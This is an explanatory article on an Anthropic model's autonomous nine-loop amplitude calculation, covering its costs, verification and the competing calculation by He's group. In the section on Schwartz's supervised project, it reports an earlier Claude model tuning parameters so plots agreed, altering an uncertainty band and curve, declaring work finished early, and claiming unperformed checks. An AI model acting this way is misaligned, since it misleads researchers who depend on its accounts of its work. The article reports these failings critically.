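In his guest post, von Hippel wrote that his challenge was beaten "a month later". Only 24 days remained in the month after 7 August, and the physicists needed time to read the post and choose a problem. The latest starting date in the table assumes that the direct route, whose program ran for about a week, was complete when they contacted him.

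According to 张, Anthropic's announcement described Claude as running continuously for several days. Antipov said the direct route's computation took about a week on 96 processor cores. The two durations are consistent, but they may measure different things. While a long program runs, the language model has little to do except check the output occasionally and write a progress report every few hours. Claude could have spent a few days planning, writing and correcting code, and much of the remaining time waiting.

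The week may not be exact either. 新智元 wrote that the cost of running the code was equivalent to renting 96 processors for a week. If that describes only the amount of computing, a machine with 192 processors could have finished in half the time. The processor time would be the same in both cases:

96 processors × 7 days × 24 hours = 16,128 processor-hours

A single processor would need about 1.8 years for this. A Python program normally uses one processor at a time, so Claude must have divided the work into parts that could run in parallel. The total is still modest for this field, at about a sixth of the 100,000 processor-hours that von Hippel had mentioned earlier in the summer for another calculation.

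The hardware and running time for the form-factor route are not public. If that route also took a week and the physicists ran the two routes one after the other, the work would have taken two of the three weeks available. They could also have run both at once, or finished the second route after contacting von Hippel.

### Fable 5.1 before its release

Fable 5.1 was not yet on sale when the physicists told von Hippel they had finished. Vonk (2026) covered the launch the day it happened, 1 September, in *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*, and described the model as generally available from then on. 新智元 also gave 1 September. A short Chinese news item from 钛媒体, *Anthropic发布Claude Fable 5.1和Mythos 5.1，性能超越前代、成本最高降45%*, gave 2 September, probably because of the time difference.

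Nobody outside Anthropic could buy access to Fable 5.1 in August, but it was available by 25 September, when von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that Anthropic "didn't use an internal model". He seems to have meant that the model was available by then, since he was counting on other scientists to try it themselves.

The simplest explanation is that the two physicists, as employees, used Fable 5.1 shortly before its release. Another possibility is that they got the August answer with an older model and repeated the work with Fable 5.1 in September, though none of the published accounts mentions a second run. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, but Anthropic had to take it offline three days later under a US government directive.

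Anthropic also offers the same model as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Fable's safeguards block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*. They would be unlikely to interfere with a calculation about gluons, so it probably makes no difference which version the physicists had. Any adjustments to the model between the run and the release would matter more, but Anthropic has not said whether it made any.

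The August run almost certainly used the model released publicly on 1 September, or a nearly final copy of it, through access that the public did not have.

### A hundred dollars of processor time

Running the direct route's code cost about $100. Divided by 16,128 processor-hours, that is 0.6 cents per hour, which is very cheap.

In 2025, Amazon, the largest cloud company, charged roughly four to five cents an hour for each virtual processor on its standard computing servers. At those rates, running 96 virtual processors for a week would cost between $650 and $800. Cloud prices have not fallen nearly enough since then to explain the difference.

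There are cheaper ways to get the same hardware. Cloud companies sell spare capacity at discounts of up to 90% if they can take the machine back at short notice. The $100 figure implies a discount of about 85%, which is within that range. A program on such a machine has to save its progress regularly, or an interruption could destroy days of work. Some smaller companies also rent out whole servers for a few hundred dollars a month, which can come to less than $100 a week. Or the physicists may have used a machine that Anthropic already had and estimated what its time was worth.

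The hourly price per processor also depends on what counts as a processor. Antipov wrote "cores" and 新智元 wrote "CPUs". On most cloud servers, one physical core counts as two virtual processors, and 96 virtual processors is a standard size. If the machine had 96 physical cores, a cloud customer would have paid for 192 virtual processors, at only 0.3 cents an hour each.

A careful buyer could therefore have paid $100 for the run. An ordinary cloud server rented by the hour would have cost six to eight times as much. Many academics would pay less than $100, because their universities give them time on a shared cluster at little or no charge.

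### The language model's share

Antipov and 新智元 both put the cost of each route at $1,000 to $2,000 for an ordinary user. Two routes would cost $2,000 to $4,000, which agrees with the "few thousand dollars" in the press. Von Hippel's figure of "$1,000 or so" is at the low end of the range for one route.

These are estimates of what a customer would have paid. The physicists were using a model made by their employer, Anthropic, which has not published what the work cost it. Fable 5.1 had no public price in August, so the estimates presumably use the September prices.

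Von Hippel wrote that "90% or more of the compute cost was from the LLM". The figures for the direct route are consistent with this. Running the code cost $100, so the LLM accounted for 90% of the cost if the whole route cost $1,000, and 95% if it cost $2,000.

The model's share of the bill depends on the very low price for processors. If an ordinary cloud server cost $650 to $800 and the model still cost $900 to $1,900, the model's share would drop from nearly all of the bill to between 53% and 75%.

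Nobody has published a separate figure for the form-factor route. If the 90% also applies to it, running its code cost at most $100 to $200, which would buy roughly 16,000 to 32,000 processor-hours at 0.6 cents an hour.

Von Hippel called the proportion "crazy" and said the work had used about ten times as much computer power as it would have needed if a human had written the code. His comparison uses money to measure computing, which is rough because a language model's price also covers its development and the company's other expenses, and because the model runs on different chips from the Python code. The comparison also leaves out the human's pay. A postdoctoral researcher who earns $65,000 a year costs $1,250 a week before benefits, so the model's bill for one route would pay for about four to eight working days. Few researchers could write and debug a program for a nine-loop bootstrap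 in that time.

### How many tokens the money buys

Anthropic charges for its models by the token, a word or part of a word. The press accounts give no token counts for either route, but the prices allow a rough estimate. 钛媒体 listed three for Fable 5.1:

| Type of token | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Input, which the model reads for the first time | $10 |
| Output, which the model writes | $50 |
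| Cache reads, which the model has already processed | $0.25 |

The price of cache reads matters most in a long job, because each time Claude runs a program and looks at the result, it needs the whole conversation so far, including its earlier code and notes. Reprocessing 200,000 tokens of that conversation would cost $2 at every step. Anthropic therefore stores the intermediate results of this processing in a cache, and reading them back costs 5 cents. The same read would have cost 20 cents with Fable 5.

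The only price change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was a 75% cut for cache reads. According to 钛媒体, Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work and up to 45% less for long agentic tasks. If the 45% saving comes entirely from cache reads, they must have made up 60% of the old bill, since three-quarters of 60% is 45%, and they make up about 27% of the new one.

The nine-loop job was this kind of agentic work. If cache reads made up the same proportion of the direct route's $900 to $1,900, they cost $250 to $520, enough for one to two billion tokens. The remaining $650 to $1,380 would pay for 13 to 28 million tokens of output, which includes all of Claude's reasoning as well as its code. The output would be smaller if Claude also read a lot of new material, such as papers and its programs' results.

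The real numbers could easily differ by a factor of two or more, because the ratio of reading to writing varies from job to job. But the estimate shows why the model cost more than the processors. The price also depends heavily on when the work is done. At Fable 5's prices, the same tokens could have cost about 80% more, or $1,600 to $3,500 for the direct route.

### An academic's budget

Von Hippel's condition in August was that the AI should use "the kinds of computer resources an academic has access to". The 96 processors clearly meet this condition, since a single large server has that many and physics departments commonly own or share such machines.

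It is less clear whether the language model meets the condition. Academics could not run Fable 5.1 on a university's computers, because Anthropic does not distribute the model, but they can pay for access, so the condition depends on whether they can afford it. Von Hippel accepted this reading and compared the cost with grants he had applied for, which had budgeted more than that for travel each year. He thought a result like this was a much better use of the money than airfare.

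He was comparing against a cost of about $1,000, but the comparison probably holds for the whole project too, since two or three trips to overseas conferences can easily cost as much as the $2,000 to $4,000 for both routes. With processors at ordinary cloud prices, the direct route alone would cost between $1,550 and $2,700, which a small grant could still cover.

A first attempt by an outside group could cost more, because the estimates are for a successful run. The number of attempts the physicists made is unknown. If only one attempt in three succeeded, an academic would expect to spend $3,000 to $6,000 for one route. The estimates also leave out human time, including the roughly two weeks Dixon spent checking the answer.

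Von Hippel also mentioned the $15 million that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which the company had announced solving earlier in September. That is about 4,000 to 7,500 times the cost of both nine-loop routes. He considered the nine-loop problem much easier, so the ratio does not show that Claude worked more efficiently. Few academics could ever spend $15 million on one problem, but he thought the nine-loop result revealed a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare could now do.

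## How the nine-loop result was checked

No nine-loop amplitude had been published when Claude finished, so the evidence that its answer is correct is indirect. It comes from a repeat of the eight-loop calculation, the agreement between Claude's two routes, and about two weeks of checks by Dixon. Each test can catch errors that the others would miss.

### Repeating the eighth loop

Claude's programs recalculated the eight-loop amplitude, and Antipov reported that a thousand randomly chosen coefficients all matched the published values.

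A sample of a thousand coefficients would probably reveal widespread errors but could miss rare ones. If a fraction f of the coefficients were wrong, the chance that the whole sample would still match is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is about 1 in 23,000 if one coefficient in a hundred is wrong, and 37% if one in a thousand is wrong.

Many mistakes in a bootstrap affect many coefficients at once. If a program expands in powers of 2g² when the published result uses g², every eight-loop coefficient is off by a factor of 256, and a single comparison reveals the mistake. If a program uses 1/y_u where it should use y_u, the coefficient of every word that contains this letter an odd number of times has the wrong sign.

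The strength of the test also depends on how Claude drew the sample, which Antipov did not describe. On the surface where the duality holds, only about one in 1,700 of the possible sixteen-letter words has a nonzero coefficient. If Claude had picked a thousand words at random from all of them, there would be a 55% chance that every coefficient was zero, and a program that always returned zero would then pass. Claude presumably picked from the nonzero coefficients.

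A perfect match at eight loops can't rule out problems that first appear at nine, where there are new constants, new functions like Z, and larger coefficients. Suppose a program works modulo the single prime 101 and reads every remainder as a whole number between −50 and 50. It recovers coefficients correctly only if they lie in that range. The five-loop coefficients 72, −88, −72 and 56 would come out as −29, 13, 29 and −45. These wrong numbers would still pass the integrability test, because the first pair and the last pair each add up to −16, as the correct ones do.

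Repeating the calculation with a second prime, as Claude could do in the form-factor route, exposes this mistake at any loop order.

### What the two routes agreed on

The second test compared Claude's two nine-loop results. According to 张, they had more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients in common, and all of them agreed.

These coefficients almost certainly describe the amplitude's symbol rather than the full function. Antipov reported that the full function had been calculated only once, so the second route can't have produced all the constants that the symbol leaves out. The number of coefficients also fits a compressed form of the symbol, since the expanded form has more than 30 billion terms on the surface alone.

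The comparison may have covered only the part of the symbol that survives on the surface. At eight loops, about three-quarters of the independent derivatives that Dixon and Liu had to find involved a y letter, so most of the data needed for the complete eight-loop amplitude came from the direct route alone.

The 100,000 matches amount to fewer than 100,000 independent tests, because the bootstrap's equations relate the coefficients to one another. For example, the one-loop form factor has six coefficients, but symmetry and integrability make them all equal. If two programs' results satisfy these conditions and agree on one coefficient, they must agree on the other five. At nine loops, there are probably still far too many independent comparisons for the agreement to be a coincidence.

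### How independent the routes were

The two programs solved quite different problems. The direct route used nine letters, three variables and a square root, while the form-factor route used six letters, two variables and no root. If one program had skipped an equation or misplaced an index, the other would have been very unlikely to produce the same wrong coefficients, so their agreement is strong evidence against ordinary programming errors in the part of the symbol that Claude compared.

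The agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence against a mistake common to both. Claude planned and wrote both programs, relying on the same group's papers. If it misread a convention in one of those papers, or copied a misprinted formula, it could have repeated the mistake in both programs. Both may also have loaded the same catalogue of functions. Most such errors would have caused a mismatch in the eight-loop comparison, so the two tests complement each other.

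Both routes also depend on the same physical assumptions, including the extended Steinmann relations, which are unproved. The form factor's rules for neighbouring letters contain these relations in reverse. If the relations failed at nine loops, both programs would search for the answer among the wrong functions.

In that case, though, the equations would probably have no solution, because a function space that lacks the true amplitude is unlikely to contain another function with all the right limits. Each route gave exactly one solution, which supports both the assumptions and the result.

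If the form-factor route used the duality to take any nine-loop coefficients from the direct route, those coefficients had to match, so their agreement would not count as evidence. The comparison would still test the coefficients that Claude had to solve for.

The comparison also tested the duality. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu had derived the amplitude from the duality and checked it against known limits. Claude calculated the nine-loop amplitude directly, without using the duality, so physicists can again compare two separate calculations, as they did through seven loops.

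### Dixon's two weeks

Anthropic's team contacted Dixon on 1 September. He checked the result for about two weeks and concluded that it was correct, according to 新智元's report on his addendum to von Hippel's guest post. He would have finished around mid-September, about ten days before Anthropic's announcement.

Dixon tested a finished answer, which takes far less work than finding one. 张 described this as an independent verification, but Dixon did not calculate the amplitude a second time. His group already had tools for such tests. They had been training transformers to predict coefficients at higher loop orders, knowing they could check any candidate a machine produced.

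The press accounts do not list the limits Dixon tested or the programs he used. The best guide is the tests the eight-loop amplitude had passed, which Dixon and Liu's abstract lists as near-collinear, multi-Regge, factorization, self-crossing and origin limits.

These tests work because an amplitude's behaviour in one region is closely tied to its behaviour elsewhere. In a talk at Michigan State University in April, Dixon (2026) described amplitudes as smooth, analytic functions that factorize into simpler amplitudes in special limits. In the factorization limit, for example, the combined momentum of three of the six particles approaches that of a single massless particle. If the three are particles 3, 4 and 5, s₃₄₅ goes to zero and the ratios u and w become infinite.

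Dixon could have taken the nine-loop predictions for the self-crossing limit and the origin from existing results, but the multi-Regge test would have needed new work.

Dixon's check is strong because it was carried out separately from Claude. He had helped establish the conventions and didn't need to run Claude's programs, so he could have caught a mistake that affected both of Claude's routes. However, he tested the result against predictions from the same body of theory that Claude had used, so an error in one of those predictions could have misled them both.

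Dixon wrote that while he was validating Claude's result, Claude was also validating his group's earlier work. That work relies on several unproven patterns, such as the nine-letter alphabet, the coaction principle and the duality. Any of them could have failed at nine loops, as the relation between the MHV and next-to-MHV amplitudes did at six.

### Why a wrong answer would probably fail

If Claude's amplitude were wrong but passed every test, it would differ from the true amplitude by a nonzero function of weight 18. That function would have to come from the same space of functions, have the same symmetry and final letters, and vanish in every limit that Dixon tested.

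Very few functions can do this. At six loops, the known limits eliminated all 236 functions that had the right symmetry and final letters, and only Z lasted until order T². An accidental error is even less likely to survive, because it normally breaks the integrability conditions and produces a list of words that is not the symbol of any function.

The origin shows how detailed the predictions are. As u, v and w go to zero, the one-loop amplitude approaches

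E⁽¹⁾ → −½ (ln²u + ln²v + ln²w) − 3ζ₂

According to the exact formula, the logarithm of E contains at most two powers of these logarithms at every loop order. The nine-loop amplitude itself can have up to eighteen powers, but the terms with all eighteen can only come from multiplying the one-loop expression by itself. Expanding the exponential gives

−(ln²u + ln²v + ln²w)⁹ / (2⁹ × 9!)

The coefficient of ln¹⁸u in Claude's answer must therefore be exactly −1/185,794,560.

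The formula also predicts the terms with fewer logarithms, which multiply constants such as ζ₂, ζ₃ and their products. Since u, v and w are interchangeable, there are 241 separate coefficients to compare, not counting terms with seventeen logarithms, which can't occur because no zeta value has weight 1. Omitting 2ζ₂E⁽¹⁾, as in the two-loop example in the direct calculation, would show up here because it changes the coefficient of ln²u by ζ₂.

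### Inputs and tests

A limit loses some of its value as a test once a program has used it to fix an unknown number. If one adjusts a coefficient to make the amplitude correct in a limit, the amplitude will be correct there whether or not everything else is. The accounts of Claude's work do not identify which limits it used in this way. For the eight-loop calculation, the division was as follows:

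| Limit | What happens | Role at eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Collinear | Two neighbouring gluons become parallel | Input |
| Near-collinear, order T | The two gluons are almost parallel | One term as input, the others as a test |
| Origin | u, v and w go to zero | Input for a few unknowns, otherwise a test |
| Multi-Regge | Four outgoing particles fly apart at very different speeds | Test |
| Self-crossing | The polygon of the Wilson loop almost crosses itself | Test |
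| Factorization | Three particles together approach a single massless particle | Test |

If Claude followed the eight-loop procedure in the form-factor route, it probably used the limits in much the same way. But in the direct route it probably used the multi-Regge limit as an input, as the 2019 calculations did. If so, the multi-Regge limit would be a stronger test of the form-factor result than of the direct one.

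A limit used as an input can still test the result. If only three unknowns remain and the origin supplies 241 predictions, three suitable predictions fix the unknowns and the other 238 can be used as checks. If the amplitude were wrong, normally no values of the three unknowns would satisfy all the rest. In practice, a program imposes all the predictions at once and checks whether a solution exists.

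### The part calculated only once

The least certain part of Claude's result is the full function. Antipov reported that nobody had yet recalculated it from scratch, although separate parts and coefficients had gone through several checks. The symbol is more certain, because Claude obtained at least part of it by both routes, and Song He's group published its own nine-loop symbol on 17 September.

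The function Z, which caused the trouble at six loops, has weight 12, and the constant ζ₆ has weight 6, so their product has the same weight as the nine-loop amplitude, 18. If Claude's function contained the wrong multiple of ζ₆Z, the error would not appear in the symbol, and the two routes would still agree with each other and with He's dataset on every coefficient.

Several of the physical tests would also miss the error. The product has the right symmetry and allowed final letters. Like Z, it vanishes in the collinear limit, in the multi-Regge limit and at order T. The order-T² terms near the collinear limit would reveal the error, but they take the most work to calculate.

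A constant could be wrong in many other places. Products with ζ₄, ζ₈ and other constants also have no symbol, and the amplitude's value at u = v = w = 1 can involve up to 65 independent constants of weight 18. Most of these errors would be easier to catch than a wrong multiple of ζ₆Z. For example, a wrong multiple of ζ₂ times a typical function of weight 16 would usually show up in the collinear limit or at the origin.

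Dixon's check therefore matters more for the function than for the symbol, if he compared the constants as well as the logarithms. His group compared both at eight loops. Even so, an error in the function would be easier to overlook than one in the symbol, because fewer people and programs have checked the function.

Another group could check Claude's function without repeating the whole bootstrap. They could start from the nine-loop symbol, work out the constants weight by weight, fix them with the collinear limit and the other predictions, and compare the resulting function with Claude's. This would still be a lot of work, since even the eight-loop calculation had tens of thousands of unknown coefficients at this stage.

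### Payments and agreements

Most of what outsiders know about the work comes from people connected to Anthropic or to each other. Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma work for Anthropic. Dixon and von Hippel wrote papers together when von Hippel was a physicist, and both contributed to Anthropic's announcement.

Von Hippel's guest post ends with a note that Anthropic paid him for his time. On 4gravitons, he addressed whether readers could trust what he wrote. He had told Anthropic that he would give his own opinion and not write an advertisement, and that it could propose only light edits. He had also avoided signing anything, even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could tell readers if the company pressured him.

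Anthropic asked him to clarify a few points and add more scientific detail. He said he did not change the message or the conclusions.

Von Hippel had asked for the payment himself because he is a freelance writer and the post took time away from paid journalism. The rate was a little higher than the lower-paying outlets offer and a little lower than the higher-paying ones. He did not expect the work to lead to a longer business relationship, and he concluded by saying that he could be trusted.

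These terms are a good reason to take his opinions as his own. They lend less support to the factual account of the run, because he had not seen Claude's logs and relied on what the two physicists told him. Dixon is the important source on the separate question of whether the amplitude is correct.

None of the press accounts describes the terms on which Dixon did his check. 新智元 reported that his team had been stuck on nine loops since finishing eight in 2023. An error in Claude's answer would have left the record open, so he had a scientific reason to look for mistakes. But a correct answer also reflected well on him, because Claude had used the methods he helped develop.

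### Files for outside checks

Besides Dixon's judgement, readers can consult a complete set of results, with reference values and a description of the checks, on a page of Mishra-Sharma's personal website that Antipov linked to. 张 reported that the files were on Zenodo, but Antipov's only Zenodo link leads to the dataset from He's group. Anthropic may have put copies in both places, or 张 may have confused the two releases.

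The first thing to test is one's own software. SLAC's page has the eight-loop amplitude in the same kind of format, along with its values at u = v = w = 1. A physicist who can reproduce those values with a program knows that it reads the format correctly. After that, a program can test Claude's files in roughly this order:

1. Check that mixed derivatives agree in either order. Each equation involves only a small part of the data, so one can start with a sample.
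2. Exchange u, v and w, and then reflect the collision in a mirror, to see whether the amplitude stays the same.
3. Integrate from u = v = w = 1 to the reference points and compare the results with the published reference values.
4. Take the amplitude to the collinear limit, the origin and the other limits, and compare it with the known predictions.

The third step tests whether the user has understood the files, but not whether Claude's answer is correct. If the reference values come from the same calculation, they share any errors in it. Only the fourth step compares the complete function with information from outside that calculation.

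Comparing the result with the eight-loop amplitude also gives a quick, rough test, because successive coefficients in the series should eventually differ by a factor of about −16. In regions where the ratios have already settled, the nine-loop amplitude should have the opposite sign and be about 16 times as large. This test would expose a wrong overall sign or the wrong choice of coupling within minutes, but it would not detect a wrong multiple of ζ₆Z.

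Outsiders can check Claude's answer but not how it got there, because its programs are unreleased. 张 noted that physicists still have to examine and understand the details of the method.

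## The other nine-loop calculation and the physicists' responses

A second group reached nine loops with much less help from AI. Song He, of the Institute of Theoretical Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two students, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li, posted their results on Zenodo on 17 September 2026, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They worked on the same problem at almost the same time, so their calculation is the best available comparison for judging what Claude's autonomy added.

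Claude may well have finished first. Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma had an answer by the end of August, and von Hippel heard from He's group a few days after hearing from them, as 新智元 reported. It is unclear when He's group finished its calculation.

### Symbols without constants

He's group calculated symbols, not full functions, but covered more amplitudes than Claude did, obtaining the next-to-MHV amplitude as well as the MHV one. By 1 October, when Han interviewed He for *China Science Daily*, the group had gone on to ten loops.

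| Result | Claude | He's group |
|---|---|---|
| MHV amplitude, nine-loop symbol | Yes | Yes |
| MHV amplitude, nine-loop function | Yes | No |
| Next-to-MHV amplitude, nine-loop symbol | No | Yes |
| Both amplitudes, ten-loop symbols | No | Yes |
| Three-gluon form factor | Nine-loop symbol | Ten-loop symbol |

Less than a week after Anthropic announced the nine-loop result, nine loops was no longer the highest order reached for the symbol, but Claude's function still went one loop further than any that physicists had published before.

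The symbol omits constants that are needed to calculate the amplitude's numerical value for given u, v and w. Physicists who want to know whether successive coefficients approach a ratio of −16 can therefore use Claude's function but not He's ten-loop symbol, and turning a symbol into a function takes a lot of work.

The symbol is enough for finding patterns among the coefficients. He regards high-loop calculations as a kind of theoretical experiment, in which physicists test whether relations they noticed in simple cases continue to hold. His next-to-MHV results allow some tests that Claude's answer does not. For example, physicists needed both the MHV and next-to-MHV amplitudes to test the relation between them that broke down at six loops.

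Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that the other group had obtained "most of the result". That is fair for the MHV amplitude if the symbol counts as the main part of the answer.

### Comparing the two datasets

Both groups have a nine-loop MHV symbol, and comparing the two would be an excellent check on Claude's. He's group posted its data before Anthropic published Claude's files, and people designed its programs. If Claude misread a convention the same way in both of its routes, He's result would be very unlikely to contain that mistake. Neither 新智元 nor 韩 mentioned such a comparison.

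Comparing symbols would take less work than checking the full function, because many differences in convention disappear at symbol level. For instance, after its leading 1, the constant ρ contributes only zeta values, which have no symbol, so two groups could choose different versions of ρ and still get the same list of words. But they would still need to agree on the coupling and on how to divide out the infinite factor.

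The files may also use different basis functions, in which case their numbers would differ even if the symbols were identical. A program can still compare the symbols without expanding billions of terms. It can pick an eighteen-letter word, follow its letters one at a time through the nested definitions in each dataset, and check whether the two coefficients match. Repeating this for many words, including ones with y letters, would test the part of Claude's symbol for which the form-factor route may not have provided a second result to compare against.

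### Symmetry from the start

In 2026, He's group built on algorithms that Zhenjie Li had developed while working on a doctorate with He, which made this kind of bootstrap faster. He appears to be the same Zhenjie Li who had since moved to SLAC and worked with Dixon on the recent eight-loop form factor. Xiang Li and a former postdoctoral researcher, Xuhang Jiang, then turned the steps of the calculation into reusable programs.

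Xiang Li and Jing added a new method, which uses symmetry at every step. The 2019 calculations built all the candidate functions before using symmetry to discard most of them. One can't simply discard these functions earlier, because the derivatives of a symmetric amplitude are not themselves symmetric. For example, the one-loop derivative contains ln u, which becomes ln v when u and v are exchanged.

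Instead, the students used the symmetry to split the problem into smaller parts. 韩 did not describe the mathematics, but a standard way to do this works as follows. Take two equations that turn into each other, apart from the numbers on the right, when x and y are exchanged:

3x + y = 5

x + 3y = 7

Adding them gives 4(x + y) = 12, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2(x − y) = −2. The sum is 3 and the difference is −1, so x = 1 and y = 2. Each new equation has only one unknown, the sum or the difference, so it can be solved without the other.

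In a large system, splitting the unknowns into two equal halves in this way cuts the work to about a quarter, since each half takes an eighth as many steps as the full system. A program also needs to hold only one half in memory at a time. The six orderings of u, v and w, together with mirror reflection, allow a finer split. The students' method let them construct the space of candidates on a single workstation.

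Once everything was ready, the nine-loop calculation of both amplitudes took at most half a day. After further improvements, the ten-loop calculation took less than a day. Claude's direct route needed about a week for one amplitude, but the running times are not directly comparable because Claude also had to find the constants and Han did not say what hardware the final runs used.

The group gave AI a much smaller role, using it to help with tedious calculations when they imposed physical conditions and to help automate parts of the process. According to 新智元, Dixon said that OpenAI's model GPT-6 had worked out some of the constraints, while people designed the overall calculation. A likely example of such a task is expanding a known formula for the multi-Regge limit to nine loops, which is laborious but requires no decision about how the bootstrap should work.

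### What Claude's autonomy added

He's result shows that a small group with good software could reach nine loops without an autonomous AI, and could go further than Claude in some respects. The next step was therefore less difficult by the summer of 2026 than the record's standing since 2023 suggests.

But the two calculations started from very different points. He stressed that half a day was only the running time, and that it followed a great deal of theoretical work, programming and data preparation. Claude had the published papers and tables, and it wrote its own programs in three weeks at most. Because it worked autonomously, specialists did not have to turn a known method into a working program. In a field with few specialists, that could matter more than saving computer time.

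How much work it saved is hard to estimate. Jing joined He's project just after finishing his undergraduate degree, and he still helped develop the new method. A beginner with a good supervisor and mature software can evidently contribute quickly, but Claude, unlike Jing, had to build everything from the papers. A better comparison would be the time a strong graduate student would need to write a nine-loop program without access to any group's code.

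Another advantage of He's way of working is that later projects will be able to use the new algorithm, which his group plans to add to AsymBoot, its automated software package. Without Claude's programs, another physicist who wants to calculate a related quantity would have to start again or pay to have Claude do it.

### Schwartz's two weeks of supervision

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published an account of a physics project in which Claude needed much closer supervision. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described guiding an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a calculation using only text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The aim was to correct the prediction at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual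 approximations fail.

Schwartz first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, much as Anthropic's physicists later did with the nine-loop amplitude. All the leading models failed. He then had Claude follow a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages, but Claude declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks.

After three days Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional, but it had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. In one plot it left out part of the uncertainty, which it considered too large, and then altered the curve to make it smoother. The formula the whole paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the problem was, and Claude then corrected it after one short prompt.

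The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimated that it would normally have taken a year, and he considers the paper a valuable contribution. But he concluded that AI was not yet doing science from start to finish.

Several of the weaknesses he listed would be serious in a calculation that runs for days unsupervised. Claude kept returning to textbook conventions after he told it to use others. It claimed to have verified results it had not checked, and it tended to stop looking for errors after finding one.

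A better model probably explains part of the difference, since Fable 5.1 did the nine-loop work about eight months after the draft with the faked plots. The problem was also more suitable, because Claude could test its programs against the published answers for the eight lower loop orders. Schwartz's calculation had no such answers, and he had to tell Claude which standard checks to make, each of which revealed mistakes.

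Running Fable 5.1 on his original prompt would help separate the two explanations. If it still faked plots, the problem's built-in checks would explain much of the nine-loop success, whereas a correct paper would mean that the model itself had become much more reliable.

He had GPT and Gemini, the models from OpenAI and Google, check Claude's calculations, and in a few cases all three missed the same terms. Because AI systems could agree on a wrong answer, the agreement between Claude's two routes did not guarantee that the nine-loop result was correct. This is another reason Dixon's outside check was important.

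Both projects needed about two weeks of an expert's attention, Schwartz's while Claude was working and Dixon's after it had finished. The nine-loop run needed much less supervision, but an expert still had to decide whether the answer was right. Experts might not spend that long checking a less prominent result, though it might not need such a long check.

### Scooped twice

Dixon wrote in his addendum to the guest post that most theorists he knew had already accepted that language models would change physics, but didn't know when it would happen to them. It happened to him on 1 September, when Anthropic contacted him. Dixon then learned about He's result, which meant he had been scooped first by a machine and then by a human working with one. Dixon joked that people seemed to enjoy telling him they had finished nine loops.

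Dixon wasn't heartbroken, and 新智元 summarised his two reasons. The first was that his group had been training transformers to predict higher-loop results, so it had expected a machine to propose answers. Claude is also a transformer, though Dixon guessed it was about a million times as large as his group's models. The second reason was that Claude had succeeded with methods that he and his collaborators had developed. He wrote that Claude might understand their 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors. The remark is partly a joke, but it has some basis, since Claude had to turn instructions from those papers into a working program.

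Kyle Cranmer, who works with Dixon on the transformer project, wrote on X that he was still taking in the news that Anthropic had scooped their group. He said he was not too surprised, but wished the group had had the time and resources to put into the problem.

A shortage of time among people who could write the programs probably held academics back more than computing costs, which alone can't explain why academics had not finished first.

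### The complaint about consultation

On 4gravitons, von Hippel considered whether it had been reckless to post his challenge in public. When he posted it in August, AI companies had usually spoken to an academic before trying to solve a problem, and he expected them to do so again. He was "more than a little blindsided" when Anthropic's physicists solved it on their own and contacted Dixon afterwards. He felt lucky that Dixon did not seem angry with him, and would have understood if Dixon had been.

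A group that learns early that a company is about to finish a calculation can work on a related problem instead, such as the next-to-MHV amplitude. Early notice matters most for students, who may otherwise spend their first months of research on a result that someone else publishes.

In Anthropic's defence, von Hippel had publicly invited AI companies to try the problem, and Volovich, a specialist in the field, had helped propose it as a test. Anthropic also told Dixon more than three weeks before it announced the result. Its physicists could have told him about the attempt in August without asking for his advice. Asking for advice would have made it harder for outsiders to judge what Claude could do without an expert's help. Neither 新智元 nor 张 reported a response from Anthropic to the complaint.

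### How the physicists judged the result

Von Hippel thought many people would be more surprised than he was, because he had been following what scientists were doing with these systems. He learned little from the result about whether AI could make a field-defining breakthrough. Von Hippel considered the result a significant next step in an existing research programme. The calculation by He supported that view because it got most of the way with little AI.

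新智元 more dramatically compared the result to the Go program AlphaGo's first victory over Lee Sedol, and described the surprise at a machine mastering something that belonged to human intuition. The comparison does not fit well, because Claude's task had explicit rules and most of the difficulty lay in applying them without mistakes on a very large scale. The report also suggested that science has more easy problems left than people had thought, which fits the evidence better. Two groups solved this problem within weeks of each other using mostly known methods, so it had probably been within reach for some time.

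It is unclear how many other problems are like this. Schwartz distinguishes projects for a second-year graduate student, which have established methods and a clear goal, from more advanced ones, where the student has to choose a direction and may discover that the original question was wrong. The nine-loop problem is enormous, but it belongs with the second-year projects. Success on it is good evidence about other problems of that type, but much weaker evidence about the advanced ones.

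He made a similar distinction about training students. He said they can start developing intuition and interpreting results earlier because AI and automated tools can take over some of the technical work. In his view, the scarce resources are now attention, scientific taste and judgement. He encourages his students to use AI, but they must be able to explain in their own words which conditions they used, why they calculated as they did, how they checked the result and what it means.

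Schwartz was glad to hand over the routine work but noted that graduate students learn a lot by doing it. If Schwartz is right, He's students may need to do some of the tedious calculations to develop the judgement He wants them to have.

Dixon already considered it a great triumph that a language model could carry out the complex recipe his group had devised and organise the computation. He said the deeper shock would come when such models propose new physical principles and insights before people do. Even Claude's most inventive step, its early use of antipodal duality, applied a relation that Dixon's group had discovered. Explaining why the duality holds would be much closer to what he had in mind.
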